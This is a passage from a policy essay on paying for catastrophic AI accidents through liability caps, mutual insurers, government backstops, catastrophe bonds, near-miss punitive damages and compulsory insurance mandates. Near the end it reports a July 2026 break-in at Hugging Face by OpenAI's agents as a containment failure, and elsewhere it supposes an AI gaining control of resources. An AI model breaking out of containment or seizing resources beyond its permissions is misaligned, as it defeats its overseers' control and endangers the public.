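If each of a member's five rivals has a 1% chance of such an accident every year, the member's expected cost from them is

5 × 1% × $10 billion = $500 million a year

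Halving one rival's risk would save the member $50 million a year. All five companies exposed to that rival would together save $250 million a year, so they have a reason to pay for joint inspections that none of them would fund alone.

Members would also learn from those inspections what their competitors are about to release. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. If it could raise prices by 1% without losing customers, it would gain $680 million a year, more than it would save if its rivals had no more accidents. The members would therefore have a stronger motive to collude than to monitor each other. INPO's success does little to ease this concern, because most of its founding utilities had regional monopolies and lost no customers by sharing what they knew.

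AI companies are moving toward cooperation even without shared liability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* (2026). *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree to limits on developing ever more powerful models. Such an agreement might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also restrict supply, as a cartel does. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption could cover inspections, incident reports and safety research, but not prices. Release dates are harder to deal with because a delay can be a real precaution, and it would be safer to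 let a regulator decide them than competitors.

Another option is a mutual insurer, which the developers would own together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a 2026 article by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes one that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Kvist work for the same insurance company as Trout and have the same commercial stake. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, also by the three of them, describes their precedent, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual spread methods of fire prevention and encouraged people to build in brick.

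A mutual can collect premiums in advance and charge careless members more, which isn't possible with a bill sent after an accident. But only a handful of frontier developers would share the losses, whereas a fire mutual spreads them over many houses. Frontier developers also use similar methods, so the same flaw could cause accidents at several of them. Unless the mutual buys reinsurance, all its money comes from the companies it insures. In a 2025 article, Trout still prefers a mutual to a captive insurer and would bar pure captives.

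### The government pays

Under US launch law, the government may pay for some losses above the insured amount. For each license, the Federal Aviation Administration calculates a "maximum probable loss", set so that claims from the uninvolved public should have no more than a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding it. The launch company must insure that amount or show that it can pay it, up to $500 million or the most insurance available at a reasonable price, whichever is less. If claims exceed the required coverage, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion, or roughly $4 billion after adjustment for inflation since 1989, but Congress must first approve the money. The launch company is responsible for any losses beyond that.

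The government has never had to pay. When SpaceX's Starship rocket broke up in January 2025 and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, the reported damage was minor. The insurance requirement encourages some care, because the required amount depends on the rocket, its route and the people underneath, and a company can reduce it by choosing a safer route. But the FAA's calculations were crude. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the agency still valued each casualty at $3 million, the figure it had used since 1988.

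An AI regulator could set a maximum probable loss for each new model, but it would have nothing like the FAA's simulations of where debris would fall. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should have the most severe AI risks priced anyway, since it already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

The launch companies get the government's promise for free. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), a second paper, proposes that the government charge AI developers for a similar promise. Above a threshold of computing power, every developer would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of a disaster too large to insure. In the example of the six developers, each would pay $200 million a year for a 1% annual chance of leaving the government with a $20 billion bill.

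To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own, using Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian Truth Serum". Each expert answers a question, such as how likely a given disaster is from a model of a given size, and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then scores

ln(share of experts who gave it / share the experts predicted)

If 30% choose an answer that the group expected 20% to choose, it scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If only 10% choose it, it scores −0.69. People tend to overestimate how many others share their view, so each expert should expect their own sincere opinion to be more common than the group predicted. Each expert therefore does best by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee and imposing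 heavy fines for collusion.

The method rewards experts for sincere answers, but sincere experts can all be wrong, and the scoring doesn't check their answers against real disasters. Trout also recommends that the fee depend on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fee based only on effective compute would repeat a fault that Trout finds in the government's old nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more carefully.

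Some of the revenue would go to safety research through a matching formula. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, it receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. A single developer who gave $4 million would get no match. The formula favors research that many developers want but none would fund alone.

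*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes keeping private companies between the developer and the government. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme ones. Trout would rather leave insurers out of the coverage for extreme losses so that the government can influence developers' incentives directly.

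### Investors pay

Private investors could cover part of the top layer of losses by buying catastrophe bonds. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and holds the proceeds in escrow, in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster defined in the contract (the trigger) occurs, the money in escrow pays for the damage and the investors lose their principal. Otherwise, they get their principal back when the bond matures.

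Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose such bonds for frontier developers. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could profit from the market. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and, because the risk is so uncertain, add four to six times that amount to attract investors:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

A developer with enough money could post its own assurance bond for about the same cost. In the earlier example, it would lose 8% a year in returns, plus the 2% expected loss. Developers without enough money could still use a catastrophe bond, which is its advantage over an assurance bond. Reti and Weil would also add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety, so that careful developers paid less.

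If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million, and Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of the losses from a $100 billion accident. Anthropic could afford much more. At a 12% coupon, $20 billion of bonds would cost it $2.4 billion a year, about 3.5% of its revenue. Finding buyers would be harder, since $20 billion is roughly a third of the existing catastrophe bond market. An AI disaster would also probably lower technology share prices, so investors would lose money on the bonds and on other investments at the same time.

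Their caution makes the price climb much faster than the risk. Let q be the annual chance that the trigger occurs, r the gross return on a safe asset and a the investor's aversion to risk. In a standard model where the investor puts everything into the bond and loses all of it if the trigger occurs, the required gross return is

R = −(1/a) × ln[(e^(−ar) − q) / (1 − q)]

With r = 1.04 and a = 2, the investor requires a yield of about 12% when the risk is 2%, 27% when it is 5%, and 79% when it is 10%. If the risk is above 12.5%, no yield is high enough. A fund with many other investments would accept a lower yield, but it would also have a limit on the risk it would take at any yield.

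The trigger for payment is the hardest part to design. A court award is an accurate trigger but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but someone has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Basing payment on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was at fault but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure causes the money to be set aside and a court later releases it.

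The World Bank had trouble setting payout conditions even for disease, where there are official counts of deaths. Its 2017 pandemic bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

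A variant called the AI risk bond lets each developer write its own trigger, on the theory that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might go wrong. Auditors would rate the developer, and investors would supposedly demand a higher yield if the trigger was weak. They might well do so if the trigger was vague, but they should accept a lower yield if it was so narrow that it almost never occurred, because they lose money only when it does. The developer would be glad to pay less, and the victims have no say in the contract. A regulator would therefore have to set the trigger if the bonds are to count toward a financial responsibility requirement.

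### Are caps and backstops subsidies?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. How strongly the criticism applies to a similar cap for AI depends on how much the developer could have paid without it.

In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, if the developer at fault had $10 billion and no insurance, the shared scheme would reduce the victims' shortfall from $90 billion to $20 billion. A developer with Anthropic's $131 billion could have paid the whole sum. If the scheme limited that developer's liability to its insurance and one $10 billion premium, the developer would keep $121 billion, its rivals would pay $50 billion, and the victims would still be $20 billion short. The nuclear design would therefore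 weaken both deterrence and compensation if applied to a rich developer.

Under Friedman's simplest rule, the other developers pay only after the one at fault has run out of money. Friedman would consider exceptions, such as for a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, but every developer would claim to qualify.

A government backstop moves the cost from victims to taxpayers. If the government promised to pay the last $20 billion without charging a fee, it would give each developer a subsidy worth $200 million a year, or $1.2 billion for all six. Trout argues that much of this subsidy exists already, because no government can credibly refuse to help the victims of a disaster or rescue a critical industry. That is a good reason to charge developers a fee, but it doesn't justify a cap. Tran asks why the public should underwrite a technology that, unlike vaccines and renewable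 energy, does not clearly produce public goods. Trout answers that frontier AI could benefit everyone, so premiums should stay affordable. But a government can pay for those benefits directly, without making accidents cheaper for the companies that cause them.

Trout proposes limiting the danger with an expiry date, or with rules that shift more of the risk to private companies over time, and cites the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent. Congress has extended the Act's authority to cover new reactors five times, most recently until 2065.

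## Compulsory insurance for AI and whether insurers can price it

Caps, pools and government backstops all build on a first layer of insurance. Frontier developers cannot yet buy much of that first layer, and no law requires them to buy it. Weil has proposed such a law since 2024.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability with two other changes. Developers would have to carry liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced model. Courts could also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe.

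In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil described an insurance requirement that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the most harm the model could do and require that much coverage. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer willing to write a policy it could afford. Weil trusts this more than licensing, which requires the government to make a yes-or-no decision on whether a model is safe enough.

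The insurer would also provide a second opinion on a model's risks. Liability does little to restrain a developer that thinks its models are harmless. Weil's example was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Under the mandate, Meta could not go ahead unless an insurer shared that confidence.

### Damages for near misses

Insurance can't pay for a disaster larger than all the money available, so Weil would charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that reaches court. For the developer to face an expected bill of $1 billion, the award has to be

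$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each plaintiff

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, here $1 billion. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

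Say the near miss injures one plaintiff, who is owed $50 million, and EP equals EA. Before the release, the expected compensable harm was 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. The award is then

$1 billion × ($50 million / $5 million) = $10 billion

which matches the first calculation. However, the same post also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $50 million and the award only $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk.

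Courts would need to use the first reading for the scheme to work. That reading also stops developers from lowering their expected bill by reducing only the risk of near misses. If a developer made near misses half as likely without making the catastrophe any less likely, the award would double to $20 billion and the expected bill would stay at $1 billion. Under the second reading, the same change would halve the expected bill.

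Insurers could cover only a fraction of such an award. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 100, the award would be $100 billion, but Weil told Filan that the largest policies cover around $10 billion, and Trout's limit for one firm is $20 billion. Many liability policies also exclude punitive damages, and some states, including California, forbid insurance against them. Anthropic could pay $10 billion from its own funds, but a small developer would be judgment-proof against the near miss as well as the catastrophe unless legislators made these awards insurable.

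The awards would also depart from existing law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution. In this example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil doubts that courts will make this change on their own and favors legislation, partly because a statute would give companies the fair warning that the Constitution requires.

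Finally, developers must expect near misses. Filan worried about a system that could do serious damage without ever being caught doing something less harmful. Weil accepted that this was a gap, and wrote in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when warning shots are unlikely.

### Insurers in place of auditors

In July 2026 Weil presented compulsory insurance as a replacement for private safety auditors. Several US proposals rely on "independent verification organizations", which the government would license and AI developers would choose and pay. Weil compares them to the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. An insurer could hire the same experts, but would lose its own money if they were too lenient. The certifier Underwriters Laboratories began that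 way in 1894, backed by fire insurers worried about electricity.

Weil would add an insurance requirement to the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House. The bill would require the largest developers to retain a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months. This duty would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

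Weil says this would take "only an amendment", but the amendment would need careful drafting. The bill makes licensed auditors immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where their willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. An insurer licensed as an auditor could try to use that immunity to avoid paying on its own policy. Auditors must also be independent of the AI industry, which seems to exclude a mutual insurer owned by developers.

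Weil also argues that the government would need no AI expertise, because it would only set minimum amounts of cover and check that insurers were solvent. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 version, in which the regulator estimated the worst harm each model could cause. A single fixed minimum would be easy to set but would not rise with a model's capabilities.

### What legislators have done

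The European Parliament considered compulsory insurance for AI long before Congress did. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider compulsory insurance for certain robots, with a compensation fund for damage that no policy covered. In October 2020 it drafted a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to insure up to €2 million for death and injury, and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Each limit covered everyone harmed by the same operation of a system, so the amounts would have been negligible for a frontier developer.

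The Commission dropped both the strict liability and the insurance. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had caused their injury, and it left insurance to a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

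The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Victims must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in some cases. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a manufacturer is insolvent, member states can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme.

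Britain has gone furthest toward compulsory insurance for AI, though only for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim first, so the victim doesn't need to find the fault in the code or work out which company wrote it. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

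These provisions took effect in 2021 but apply only to vehicles on an official list, and by 2025 the government had not listed any. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with an authorization system, which the government planned to have running in the second half of 2027. The 2018 Act is therefore an untested model. It was also easier to write than a law for frontier AI would be, because British drivers already had to carry insurance.

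In the United States, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the ARCH Act would require developers to carry insurance or post a bond, and Weil's July essay mentions no pending bill that would. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill might even block a state insurance mandate, because it would bar states from requiring developers to get outside approval of their models to reduce catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that an insurer's consent is such an approval.

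Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would remove much of the liability that insurance depends on. It covers disasters much like those in the ARCH Act, with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The ARCH Act imposes strict liability, but SB 3444 would excuse a careless developer if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol. Developers would remain liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

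If SB 3444 passed, an insurance mandate in Illinois would achieve very little. Insurers would owe nothing for most catastrophes, so they would have no reason to charge for them or to inspect developers. Developers would still be liable for intentional and reckless harm, but insurers often refuse to cover it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) to California policymakers argues more generally that insurance probably won't work without liability.

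### What insurers will cover

Some insurers are leaving the market for AI cover while others are entering it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Meanwhile, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and according to Weil, Lloyd's underwriters now back policies against chatbot errors and some cyber insurers cover deepfake fraud. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also offer AI cover or help insurers price it.

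Most of this coverage protects businesses against AI that works badly, so it is weak evidence that anyone would insure a catastrophe. Trout notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough coverage for lawsuits over far smaller harms.

The most familiar objection is that insurers have too little data on losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before any had failed, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. Trout adds that testers can cheaply attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, which nobody can do with a reactor. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. Trout finds that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging, but serious reactor accidents are too rare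 to test the estimate precisely. Attacking a model also shows only what it can do, and an insurer needs to know more than that to estimate how likely a disaster is.

Correlated losses are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim each year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $200 million will be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the companies use the same AI model, and any failure would affect all of them at once, the insurer on average pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available. If investors want 8 percentage points more than the safe interest rate for tying up that money, holding it costs an extra $800 million a year. Premiums would then have to total about $900 million a year,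 even though expected losses are only $100 million.

AI models also change faster than insurance policies. Weil would insure the developer's whole business for a year at a time and reassess the risk after a big change, such as a new frontier training run. This works well for a model the developer can withdraw. But when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and the harm may come long after the policy has ended. A mandate would have to state which year's insurer pays for that harm.

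Human extinction is uninsurable, since nobody would be left to claim. Less extreme catastrophes also have little effect on the premium, because an insurer can lose no more than the policy's limit. Weil therefore confines the mandate to the insurable layer, the part of possible losses that private capital can pay. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and answer for false ones, and the government would monitor the extreme risks. Weil still expects the mandate to help somewhat with extreme risks, because better security and containment would reduce both small and large accidents. He cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which involved the kind of containment failure that a far worse accident would.

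### What cyber insurers did

The insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer even within the insurable layer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) bases this doubt on what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012 the US government hoped that cyber insurers would learn which defenses worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and judged security mainly through long questionnaires. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login check, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware took insurers by surprise, and many policyholders saw their premiums double or triple.

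According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, insurers avoided thorough inspections because they annoyed clients, who could go to a competitor. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept the findings out of written records because victims might use them in court, so even the insurers often could not tell which safeguards had been in place.

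A premium based on revenue is as bad for safety as the flat premium in the $50 billion example. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require incident reports, audits and tests, although they admit regulators would face many of the same difficulties. The two articles show how cyber insurers behaved, but they do not compare breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones.

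Trout answers that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on basic defenses that a client must have. Trout also argues that a crude premium has some value, because it rises as a developer does more business and so discourages reckless growth. Such a premium could slow the industry, but it would not reward one developer for being more careful than another.

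### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout agrees with the skeptics that insurers won't make AI safer by default, and argues that the result depends on how legislators write the mandate. A broad mandate with low limits would fail because it would cover many routine failures, which customers already punish, and leave insurers with little to lose in a catastrophe. If it also allowed captives, the richest developers would insure themselves, much as the coal companies did with self-bonds.

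Trout instead proposes a mandate for a few major developers that covers only catastrophic risks, with high limits and no pure captives. Trout would prefer that one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, cover all of these developers. If they refused to form a mutual, the government could push insurers into a joint underwriting company, a shared pool for risks that no insurer will cover alone. The US nuclear industry has both a pool and a mutual.

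Weil and Trout disagree about competition. Weil relies on it to keep prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. But this correction is slow for rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges nothing for it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and will have taken customers from more careful rivals in the meantime. A single insurer would have no rivals pushing it to underprice, and developers could not escape its inspections by going elsewhere. These advantages are the best answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, who blame competition for much of what went wrong in cyber insurance.

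AIUC would profit from a larger market for AI insurance, but a single mutual insurer could take some of its business, so Trout's proposal does not simply serve the company's interests.

### Who could still build

A mandate could price small developers out of the market. Weil answers that the industry can afford premiums in proportion to its risks, and that a company that can't pay for its own risk should change what it does. Legislators could also exempt small companies. But if they used the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, they would exempt a developer with $1.5 billion of annual revenue, or $4.5 billion over three years. Such a developer might still train a frontier model, and it is less able to pay for an accident than the larger companies the mandate would cover. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the ARCH Act, would include such a developer.

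Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability makes businesses insure injuries that victims' own health policies already cover, and that customers pay for the duplication through higher prices. This argument is strongest for everyday injuries and much weaker for a mandate limited to catastrophes, because catastrophes would overwhelm ordinary policies.

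Developers that give their models away would find a mandate especially hard. They can't monitor users or recall a dangerous version, so an insurer would probably charge them more, and they earn little or nothing from each copy to pay the premium. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) explicitly holds developers responsible for open-weight releases. Supporters of open models could reasonably fear that compulsory insurance on top of that liability would amount to a ban. Supporters of the mandate could answer that insurers should be cautious about a release nobody can reverse.

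The single insurer that Trout wants would have great power over who may build AI. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must produce evidence, and can later go to court. An insurer could stop the same work by refusing cover, without these safeguards. Trout points out that antitrust law would prevent a mutual from excluding companies arbitrarily, but a developer would have trouble proving that a refusal was arbitrary because the risk is so uncertain.

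States use assigned-risk plans to find coverage for drivers whom every insurer has turned down. A similar plan for AI would protect developers from unfair refusals. It would also let a developer release a model that every insurer had judged too dangerous, unless a regulator could still block it.
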